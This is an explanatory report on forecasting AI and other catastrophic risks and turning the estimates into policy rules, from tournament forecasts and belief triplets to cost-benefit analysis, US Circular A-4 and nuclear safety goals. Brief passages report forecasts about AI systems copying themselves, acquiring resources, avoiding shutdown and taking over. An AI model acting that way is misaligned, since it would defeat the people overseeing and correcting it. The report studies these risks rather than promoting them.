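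The sceptics and the worried group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Both groups also thought there was about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed to the extinctions that often followed when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on a continent. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

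Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their estimates. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

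The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing extinction, halving the population or making human lives very bad, and the worried group gave it a 40% chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Some sceptics considered a 1% risk high, and one thought that 1% and 25% called for the same policy response.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

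By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong …?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of those answers, the clearest failure was on AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

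The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost US$3.50 to US$4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost US$7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the trend would continue, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk, so the results do not show whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

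The errors about AI are relevant to the superforecasters' low estimates because the speed of AI progress affects the risk. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and again found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a later survey of the institute's expert panel conducted in May and June 2026, gives a rough measure of how much such an error matters. Experts estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than 10% of humanity within five years in a slow scenario, where AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and in a rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical work.

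| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the overall risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities and medians combined like averages, these figures would imply that the experts gave rapid progress about a one in four chance. Someone who thinks rapid progress is more likely than that should expect a higher risk, even if they accept all the experts' other judgements.

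The same article introduced a dashboard, updated weekly, on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks after researching each question themselves. Cascade models need conditional forecasts, which estimate what happens to one risk if another event occurs. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that it is not yet known whether they can make conditional forecasts.

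### Whether policy may rest on such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of AI catastrophe, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government must be able to explain any probability it uses to justify a restriction. They think governments cannot do this for AI, because the reference classes are poor, there is no theory to work from, and subjective estimates vary by orders of magnitude.

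A good forecasting record does not show that someone can judge small risks accurately, because scoring methods barely detect exaggeration of those risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same unless the true probability is below 1%, in which case G says 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

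Only about one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and G loses very little on each of those. With a logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters more heavily the less likely they thought the actual outcome was, the average difference between F and G is about 0.01², or 0.0001, per question. Chance alone moves the score on a single question by about 0.3, so an evaluator would need around 100 million questions to distinguish F from G reliably. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the evaluator would need about a trillion.

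Defenders of forecasting reply that people can score predictions about the events leading up to a catastrophe. In December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 70% by 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Scoring also revealed errors in the tournament's forecasts about AI. But wars have precedents, and the tournament's results so far provide no evidence that forecasters who are accurate on such questions are also accurate about extinction.

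The example of F and G is also a weaker objection than it looks when the dispute is between 0.1% and 25%. Suppose someone gave a 25% chance to each of 20 independent events and none of them happened. If 25% were right, the probability of that would be only 0.3%, so 20 questions would be enough to show that the estimates were too high. But nobody has 20 events comparable to losing control of AI, and this lack of a reference class is the stronger half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

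A second reply is that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one implicitly. A legislator who rejects a safeguard as too expensive is assuming that the risk is below some level, even if nobody states it. Narayanan and Kapoor imply a number themselves. When Lina Khan, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their own limit for optimism at roughly 0.015%. In their defence, they recommend policies that work over a wide range of risks, and a government can often choose such a policy without settling on one figure. RAND, an American research organisation, chose not to centre its report on probabilities, while some funders have offered prizes for arguments that would change their estimates.

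One of their readers raised a third objection: if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or that it would increase the risk, yet Narayanan and Kapoor assert both. They address this point in a note, writing that only the people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates, not those who would leave things alone.

That is a view about the burden of proof, and no forecasting study could settle it. Someone who puts the burden on the developers of a dangerous technology, as many governments do for medicines, could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasting and still favour restrictions. Their criticism shows that a survey median cannot by itself justify a costly law, but not that the risk is small.

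### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

The probability of a catastrophe that has never happened is hard to judge, partly because a single number mixes what people know with what they don't. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes separating the two with a method called Dempster–Shafer theory.

Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You have evidence of a star on one side in six, and Lohn calls this fraction, 1/6, the "belief" in a star. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

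For a catastrophe, Lohn writes the evidence as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is the certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and probability is C / (C + N), which leaves ignorance out. The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Two very different triplets can give the same probability:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
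|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.001 / 0.004 = 0.25 |

An expert who gives the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and sees the outcome as chance, like a spin of a roulette wheel. More research would not help much, so a policymaker should ask whether a one-in-four risk is acceptable and what would reduce it. An expert who gives the second triplet has almost no evidence either way. Research and monitoring could then change the estimate a lot in either direction, which favours funding both and avoiding irreversible steps.

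The second 25% is also sensitive to small changes in the evidence. If N fell from 0.003 to 0.001, the probability would jump to 50%. The second figure depends on the choice of Lohn's formula as well. Another common convention divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which leaves the first triplet at 25% but raises the second to 49.9%.

Lohn shows that the sceptics and the worried group could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and still reached different probabilities. A triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' probability of 0.001, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the worried group's 0.25. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much remains unknown. The reasons participants gave suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for one, but nobody asked them for triplets.

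When analysts use this method to combine experts' judgments, the same two statements can yield a belief in catastrophe of 3% or 32%, depending on how the analysts interpret them and which rule they apply. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another, working independently, is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 0.32, and plausibility is 1. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. Dempster's rule redistributes the conflict proportionally and gives a belief of 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 0.03, with a plausibility of 0.32.

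Lohn accepts that this variety is an important shortcoming, and that a triplet is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable. People have also had less practice at estimating belief than probability. Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event.

### Two recent personal estimates

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes this estimate as an example of people making up a number because the real considerations are too complicated to keep in mind.

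Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described the risk from AI in words rather than numbers. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. By November he was speaking of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell" (Forbes Australia, November 2026).

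The two men were describing different events, since a takeover need not kill everyone, and one period was three times as long as the other. Christiano's wording can't be scored. Khan called 15% optimistic, so "high" might mean almost any probability.

Spread evenly, Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while the expert panel's 2% by 2050 is less than 0.1% a year. Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times higher, even though it is for killing everyone, which is much harder than killing a tenth of humanity, the outcome the panel considered. The gap is good evidence that informed people disagree enormously, but it does little to show who is right.

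### Checks on a published estimate

A reader can test any published probability with six questions.

- What exactly has to happen, and does the estimate assume that people will try to prevent it? The chance of a large asteroid striking the Earth might be close to zero because someone would deflect it. Cancelling the deflection programme on the strength of that figure would make the figure wrong.
- Over what period? A 10% risk by 2100 is about 0.14% a year if it is spread evenly, a seventh of the annual risk implied by 10% over ten years.
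- Does the number come from records, a model or judgement? In a model, look for the inputs that somebody had to guess. In a survey, look at the wording and whether it asked for percentages or odds.
- How did the author treat dependence? Some of the 2026 panel thought AI so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Adding their AI estimate to a separate one for pandemics would count an AI-designed pandemic twice.
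- How far apart were the individual answers, and who chose the people who gave them? A median of 3% can come from a group that nearly all said 3% or from one split between 0.25% and 12%.
- What has the forecaster, or the method, predicted correctly before? Success with elections and benchmarks counts for something, but less and less as the event becomes rarer and more distant.

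## Turning an estimate into a decision rule

Two officials can accept the same probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to pay for a measure against it if they use different decision rules. Four common rules are comparing the cost with the expected loss, setting a fixed limit on risk, taking precautions without waiting for proof, and choosing an option that performs acceptably across many models.

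A larger version of the hillside example shows how they differ. Suppose that, as with the fire and the landslide, global hazard A has a 5% chance of happening in the next ten years, and global hazard B has a 20% chance of happening if A does. If both happened, they would kill 10 million people. A government could halve the chance of both happening by spending US$100 billion.

### Cost-benefit analysis by expected loss

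Under this rule, a government adopts a measure if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

reduction in probability × damage > cost

To compare deaths with dollars, analysts use the "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay US$1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay US$10 million to prevent one expected death. US policymakers use a value of about US$10 million. At that value, the combined damage from A and B is US$100 trillion.

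| | With dependence | Assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of both hazards | 1% | 0.145% |
| Reduction from the measure | 0.5 percentage points | 0.0725 percentage points |
| Expected deaths prevented | 50,000 | 7,250 |
| Benefit | US$500 billion | US$72.5 billion |
| Cost | US$100 billion | US$100 billion |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

The analyst can also work backwards from the break-even point. The measure breaks even if the chance of both hazards is 0.2%, which means a 4% chance of B after A. An official therefore only needs to know whether that chance is above 4%, not whether it is 20% or 40%. That is much easier to answer, though still hard if A has never happened.

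Cost-benefit analysis works best for hazards with good records and for measures that are small relative to the economy. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites Mechler's 2016 review of studies on ordinary disaster prevention, which found a median benefit of about four dollars for every dollar spent. According to the same article, most economic models still treat hazards as independent. That assumption alone reverses the decision in the example.

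### How much a society should spend

Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, was one of the first to argue that cost-benefit analysis could be applied to human extinction even when the inputs were little better than informed guesses. In his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he valued the loss at US$600 trillion. At that value, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10 million is an expected loss of US$60 million a year. Posner also did the calculation in reverse, dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the disaster's cost to find the probability that the spending implies.

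Posner's US$600 trillion came to less than US$100,000 for each person then alive, about a hundredth of the value per life that US policymakers now use. He meant it as a low estimate, so a measure that passed a cost-benefit test at that value would also pass at a higher one, but a measure that failed might still be worthwhile.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. He estimates that the United States effectively spent 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to counter a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

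Jones then applies the US$10 million value of life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth US$100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. In his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if he gives no weight to future generations.

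The two calculations are less consistent than they seem. Four per cent of US GDP is less than US$4,000 per person, but by the standard value of life, avoiding a 0.3% mortality risk would have been worth US$30,000 per person. Either Americans spent far too little on Covid-19, or the standard value overstates what they will pay when a risk is large and the whole country has to pay at once.

The result also depends on whose probability estimate is used. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk, the sceptics' final estimate was 0.12% by 2100 and the worried participants' was 20%. If these figures are treated as risks of death and spread over 75 years, Jones's arithmetic gives US$160 per American per year (about 0.2% of GDP) for the sceptics and about US$27,000 (more than a quarter of GDP) for the worried group. Even the sceptics' estimate would justify spending about US$54 billion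 a year in the United States, but only if the money eliminated the risk. If it removed a tenth of the risk, the figure would be US$5.4 billion.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion by asking which arguments a democratic government can use. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. For example, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, which is worth US$3.4 trillion at US$10 million per death prevented. They object to relying on the longtermist argument that the huge number of people who might live in the future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, because governments that followed it would impose extreme costs on people alive now for small reductions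 in existential risk.

All three arguments require a measure that reduces the risk by a known amount. Without one, they set an upper limit on sensible spending but do not identify anything to fund.

### Why several catastrophes cannot be appraised one at a time

A government that funded every measure that passed a cost-benefit test when assessed alone could end up worse off than one that funded only some of them. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show why with an example. Two catastrophes will certainly strike at a future date unless someone prevents them, and each will halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date.

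The welfare measure gives extra weight to losses suffered by people who are already poor. With consumption today set at 1, welfare is −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later), so a number closer to zero is better.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

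Society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe while the other still threatened. Each measure costs 35%, so either is worth paying for on its own. But once society has paid for one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, which is less than it costs, so the best choice is to prevent exactly one.

If the example had only one catastrophe, preventing it would be worth 33%, which is less than the measure costs. The second catastrophe makes the future poorer, which raises the value of protecting what remains. The first measure is then worth buying, but buying both would be a mistake.

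Martin and Pindyck apply the method to seven catastrophes: a pandemic, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They call their inputs speculative and largely illustrative. For the pandemic, they assume a 2% chance each year, a death rate of 3.5% and a permanent prevention cost of 2% of consumption. They treat the deaths as equivalent to a 17.5% fall in consumption.

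Which catastrophes society should prevent depends on η (eta), which measures how much more a dollar matters to a poorer person. With η at 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the consumption, and with η at 4 it is worth 16 times as much. Each of the seven measures passes on its own at both values, but society should not adopt them all. At 2, it should leave out climate change and earthquakes. At 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. A higher η strengthens the case for preventing rare but severe events, such as the climate catastrophe, which is expected to cut consumption by 20%.

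Dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then considering the next can also fail. In one example with three catastrophes, the first looks by far the best to prevent, yet the best policy is to prevent the other two and accept the first. An analyst therefore has to compare every combination of catastrophes to prevent, and seven catastrophes give 128 combinations.

In Martin and Pindyck's model, efforts to avert different catastrophes draw on the same budget, and one policy can prevent both nuclear and biological terrorism. But the model doesn't include cascades, because no catastrophe makes another more likely. A full appraisal would need both the budget constraint and the conditional probabilities in the A and B example.

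The ordinary test is accurate enough for a single measure costing US$100 billion, about 0.1% of world output. It becomes misleading when measures cost several per cent of GDP, or when a government adds up hundreds of smaller measures.

### Discounting, future people and tiny probabilities

Analysts usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At a yearly discount rate r, they divide a benefit that arrives in t years by (1 + r)^t. The table shows how discounting changes the measure's US$500 billion benefit if the government pays US$100 billion today and the hazards strike 5, 50 or 100 years later.

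| Discount rate | 5 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | US$500 billion | US$500 billion | US$500 billion |
| 2% | US$453 billion | US$186 billion | US$69 billion |
| 3% | US$431 billion | US$114 billion | US$26 billion |
| 7% | US$356 billion | US$17 billion | US$0.6 billion |

For hazards in the next decade, the measure passes at every rate shown, so the choice of discount rate doesn't affect the decision. For hazards 50 years away, it passes at 3% but fails at 7%, and at 100 years it fails even at 2%. The table uses a constant value of a life. If that value rose with incomes, the later benefits would shrink more slowly.

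Economists often build the discount rate from two parts, r = δ + ηg. The first, δ, is a preference for having things sooner. The second, ηg, reflects the expectation that people will be richer later, where g is the growth rate of consumption and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 2 and consumption grows 2% a year, the second part adds 4 percentage points. But if a catastrophe shrank consumption by 1% a year, the second part would be −2%, and protecting the people made poorer would deserve extra weight. An analyst who uses a rate based on steady growth has therefore partly assumed that the catastrophe will not happen.

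Some economists reject δ on ethical grounds because it gives people less weight for being born later. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* sets δ to zero in its main model for this reason, and finds that a positive δ lowers the benefit of halving all human-caused catastrophic risk over the next century.

The weight given to future people matters most for extinction, which would prevent all later lives. It matters much less for A and B, which would kill 10 million people and leave billions alive. If Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, are right, the weight also doesn't determine whether governments should spend more than they do now. About US$50 million went towards reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. By comparison, 1% of US GDP is now about US$300 billion.

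Counting future people also allows tiny probabilities to dominate the calculation. Suppose a US$100 billion measure cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and 10 million billion people could live in the future. The expected gain is 10 million lives. At US$10 million per life, that is worth US$100 trillion, a thousand times the measure's cost. Nobody can tell a reduction of one in a billion from no reduction, so almost any project could pass this test.

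An official could ignore risks with probabilities below a cutoff, but someone could then divide one serious risk into many small ones and ignore them all. Counting only people alive today avoids the largest numbers, but it treats extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Martin and Pindyck instead measure benefits by what society would give up to get them, which can never exceed everything it has. But their calculation has no finite answer once η reaches 5, because extremely severe climate outcomes then dominate the result.

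### What US guidance now requires

US agencies follow Circular A-4, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), when they analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. The version in force dates from 2003 and has no dedicated discussion of catastrophic or existential risk.

That was also the case before 2023, and researchers tried to change it. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposed adding guidance on assessing such risks. During the public consultation on a revised Circular, the legal research institute LawAI (2023) asked OMB to clarify that the "important" effects agencies must consider include even very unlikely catastrophic threats.

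OMB's November 2023 revision of Circular A-4 lowered the discount rate to 2%. The rate was lower still for very long-term effects, reaching 1.1% for those between 2164 and 2172, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) explains that the revision also let agencies count effects on people in other countries in some cases. OMB withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) replaced the companion circular on federal programmes with its 1992 version. OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, shows no later change to A-4.

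Under the 2003 Circular, agencies should use discount rates of 3% and 7%, and may add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule has important effects on future generations. They should also formally analyze uncertainty when a rule's economic effects exceed US$1 billion a year, and could use that analysis to test different assumptions about the dependence between A and B. The Circular does not prevent agencies from counting a catastrophe, but it also has no specific instruction against treating A and B as independent.

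Geographical scope could matter more than the discount rate. Under the 2003 text, agencies are to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the 10 million deaths were spread evenly, about 400,000 would be American. Counting only those deaths would reduce the benefit of the measure from US$500 billion to US$20 billion. If the United States paid the whole cost, the measure would then fail even with full dependence.

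The withdrawal led the Environmental Protection Agency to tell its staff to change the discount rate in a tool that values the health benefits of cleaner air, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. But the 2023 version also had critics without any obvious stake in the change of government. Most of the outside experts OMB asked to review the draft thought the changes to the discount rate and scope were ill-advised, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, written by one of the reviewers. Another reviewer, Cordes (2026), supports a revision, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

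### A fixed risk threshold

Under a threshold rule, an activity may go ahead only if the probability of a given harm stays below a limit:

probability of harm at or above severity S ≤ limit for S

Suppose the limit for an event that kills 10 million people is 0.3% per decade. If A and B are dependent, the chance of both happening is 1%. The US$100 billion measure lowers it only to 0.5%, which is still over the limit, so the government would have to do more or stop whatever creates the risk. If the government assumes A and B are independent, it calculates a chance of 0.145% and need not do anything. Under cost-benefit analysis, the government would adopt the measure if A and B are dependent, but would not have to reduce the remaining 0.5%.

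A threshold suits cases where a firm profits from an activity that endangers others, because the firm cannot use its own gains to justify strangers' deaths. It also gives engineers a target in advance. Nuclear regulators use safety goals of this kind, supported by decades of component failure records.

The formula gives no reason to set the limit at 0.3% rather than 0.4%, so the limit has to be chosen on other grounds. The rule also ignores the cost of compliance. A firm could spend billions reducing the risk from 0.31% to 0.29% and then spend nothing on a cheap measure that would reduce it to 0.1%.

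Risks can also add up across firms, even if each firm stays within its own limit. If 100 firms each run an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5%. A regulator who cared about the total risk would need to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the firms.

The worst problem with using a threshold for cascades is that it turns a disputed estimate into a yes-or-no answer. To stay below 0.3%, a firm would only have to argue that B has a 5% chance of happening after A instead of 20%, which would give a joint probability of 0.25%. If the event is unprecedented, a regulator might have no data to refute the 5% estimate.

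### Precaution

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where a serious threat is uncertain. Under its weaker form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, scientific uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat does not justify delaying cost-effective protection. Under its stronger form, anyone who wants to do something that may be dangerous must first show that it is safe. The test is whether the harm would be grave and there is a credible way for it to happen.

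A government using the weaker form could adopt the A and B measure without settling on the 20% estimate, as long as it had good reason to think that A makes B more likely and considered US$100 billion a reasonable price. Under the stronger form, it could ban the activity that causes A until someone showed that the cascade would not follow.

Precaution makes most sense when the harm is irreversible, waiting has few drawbacks and, as in Lohn's second triplet, almost everything is unknown. It gives much less guidance when both choices could end in catastrophe. For example, researchers have modified H5N1 bird flu viruses so that they spread more easily among mammals. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain, but it could also teach a terrorist how to make one. An official could cite precaution either to fund the research, because of the natural strain, or to ban it,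 because of the terrorist. To choose, the official has to judge which danger is likelier and how much the research changes each, even though precaution was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

This is a good reason to treat precaution as a rule about timing and the burden of proof, and to make the comparison as soon as any evidence allows it. Phillips-Robins preferred benefit-cost analysis for US agencies while acknowledging how uncertain it would be. The economist Matt Clancy has also weighed the gains from faster science against the catastrophes it might enable.

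### Choosing what works across many models

Robust decision making, developed largely at RAND, is designed for deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities. Analysts calculate how each option would perform under many sets of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, and prefer an option that performs acceptably under most of those assumptions.

One way to compare options is by regret, the difference between an option's result and the best result available under the same assumptions. For A and B, the disputed assumption is the chance of B after A. Each option's total cost, in billions of US dollars, is government spending plus the remaining expected loss.

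| Chance of B after A | Cost of doing nothing | Cost with the measure | Regret from doing nothing | Regret from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% (independent) | 145 | 172.5 | 0 | 27.5 |
| 10% | 500 | 350 | 150 | 0 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| 40% | 2,000 | 1,100 | 900 | 0 |

If the government adopts the measure and the hazards turn out to be independent, it wastes US$27.5 billion. If it does nothing and the chance is 40%, the mistake costs US$900 billion. An official who wanted to limit the worst regret would adopt the measure without deciding which row is correct.

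The analysis can also reveal a better option than either of these. Since the decision changes at 4%, a government might first pay for research on whether A makes B more likely, or start with a cheap part of the measure and expand it if a warning sign appears. Oliver and colleagues' "watchpoints" could supply such signs.

Martin and Pindyck's results include a robust choice of this kind. They charted the best set of catastrophes to prevent for a wide range of values of η and δ. The sets differ greatly, but they all include a pandemic. A government could therefore work on preventing a pandemic before settling the argument about ethics and discounting. But the finding is robust only to changes in η and δ, because the chart uses the same guesses throughout about how likely each catastrophe is and what prevention costs.

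The method's main weakness is that the analyst chooses the rows. Removing the 10%, 20% and 40% rows would make doing nothing look best, and adding a 90% row would make the case for the measure look overwhelming. Regret also gives a far-fetched assumption as much influence as a well-supported one. An official who weights the rows to correct for this is assigning probabilities again, and if the weights are precise enough, the calculation becomes cost-benefit analysis. In the example, the measure then passes if the weighted average chance of B after A is above 4%.

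## Where modelled chains of failure already set rules: nuclear power and banking

Nuclear and banking regulators have used models of cascading failure for decades. The models have shaped the rules in both industries, but regulators rarely base a decision on a modelled probability alone.

### From a power cut to a radioactive release

A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling. Most cooling systems run on electricity, and plants keep diesel generators in case the outside supply fails, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Nuclear Reactor Risk*. A probabilistic risk assessment starts from a fault such as the loss of outside power and uses event trees and fault trees to follow thousands of possible sequences of events. Touzet and colleagues describe three levels of assessment. Level 1 estimates how often the reactor core would be damaged.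 Level 2 estimates how likely the containment building is to fail and release radioactive material. Level 3 estimates what the release would do to people and the environment.

The table shows one sequence with invented numbers. The plant has two generators, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. In the right-hand column, one failure in ten has a cause that disables both generators, such as contaminated fuel. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

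| Step | Independent failures | Some common-cause failures |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails | 1 in 10 a year | 1 in 10 a year |
| Both generators fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Power does not return before the batteries run out | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| **Core damage (Level 1)** | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 92,500 a year |
| Containment fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| **Large release (Level 2)** | 1 in 10,000,000 a year | 1 in 925,000 a year |

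Releases are too rare for anyone to check the bottom row by counting them, but engineers can check some of the rows above it. If 100 such plants test both generators every month, they run 2,400 tests a year and should see about 24 failures, including roughly one case of both generators failing for the same reason. The model multiplies measured rates like these to estimate how often a release would happen.

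### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

Before 1975, US regulators had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), they picked certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions and required plants to withstand them. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to combine fault trees and event trees for whole plants. Its summary reassured the public by comparing the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

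In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of one reactor's core melted. Touzet and colleagues point out that the new methods were well suited to this kind of interaction between faulty equipment and human error, which the older analysis had struggled to predict. The accident revived interest in these methods, but it couldn't confirm the study's probabilities, because one accident is consistent with a wide range of them.

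### The US safety goals

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, drafted the first numerical goals in 1980. The draft paired upper limits that no plant should exceed with lower levels to aim for. It also suggested that plants should spend up to US$1 million to avert one delayed cancer death and up to US$5 million to avert one early death.

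The NRC began trying out a simpler version in 1983 and adopted its final goals in 1986. The final policy left out the core-damage figure, but the NRC brought it back in 1990 as a benchmark for judging regulations.

| Measure | Goal or guideline |
|---|---|
| Risk of prompt death for an average person within a mile | No more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents (about 5 in 10 million a year) |
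| Risk of fatal cancer for people within 10 miles | No more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes (about 2 in a million a year) |
| Large release of radioactive material | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year |
| Core damage | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |

The example plant meets the core-damage benchmark in both columns, at least for this one sequence, but it meets the release guideline only if the generators fail independently. If 100 reactors only just met the core-damage benchmark, they would have about one core-damage accident a century between them, so the benchmark is less strict for a whole industry than it may sound.

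The release guideline was hard to use because nobody had defined "large". NRC staff stopped trying to define it in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. They relied instead on the core-damage benchmark and a limit of 1 in 10 on the chance that containment would fail after core damage. Together, these allow one containment failure in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the guideline allowed large releases.

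The NRC does not license plants on the basis of these numbers. In 1990, its commissioners judged the uncertainties too large for that, and a plant qualified by meeting fixed engineering requirements. The numbers have more influence when the NRC considers safety upgrades to existing plants beyond what "adequate protection" requires. It may order an upgrade only if it would substantially increase safety and justify its cost, and staff screen proposals using the estimated fall in core-damage frequency. The model is used directly here, and its results can be grounds for rejecting a new safety requirement as well as for adopting one.

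### What Fukushima revealed

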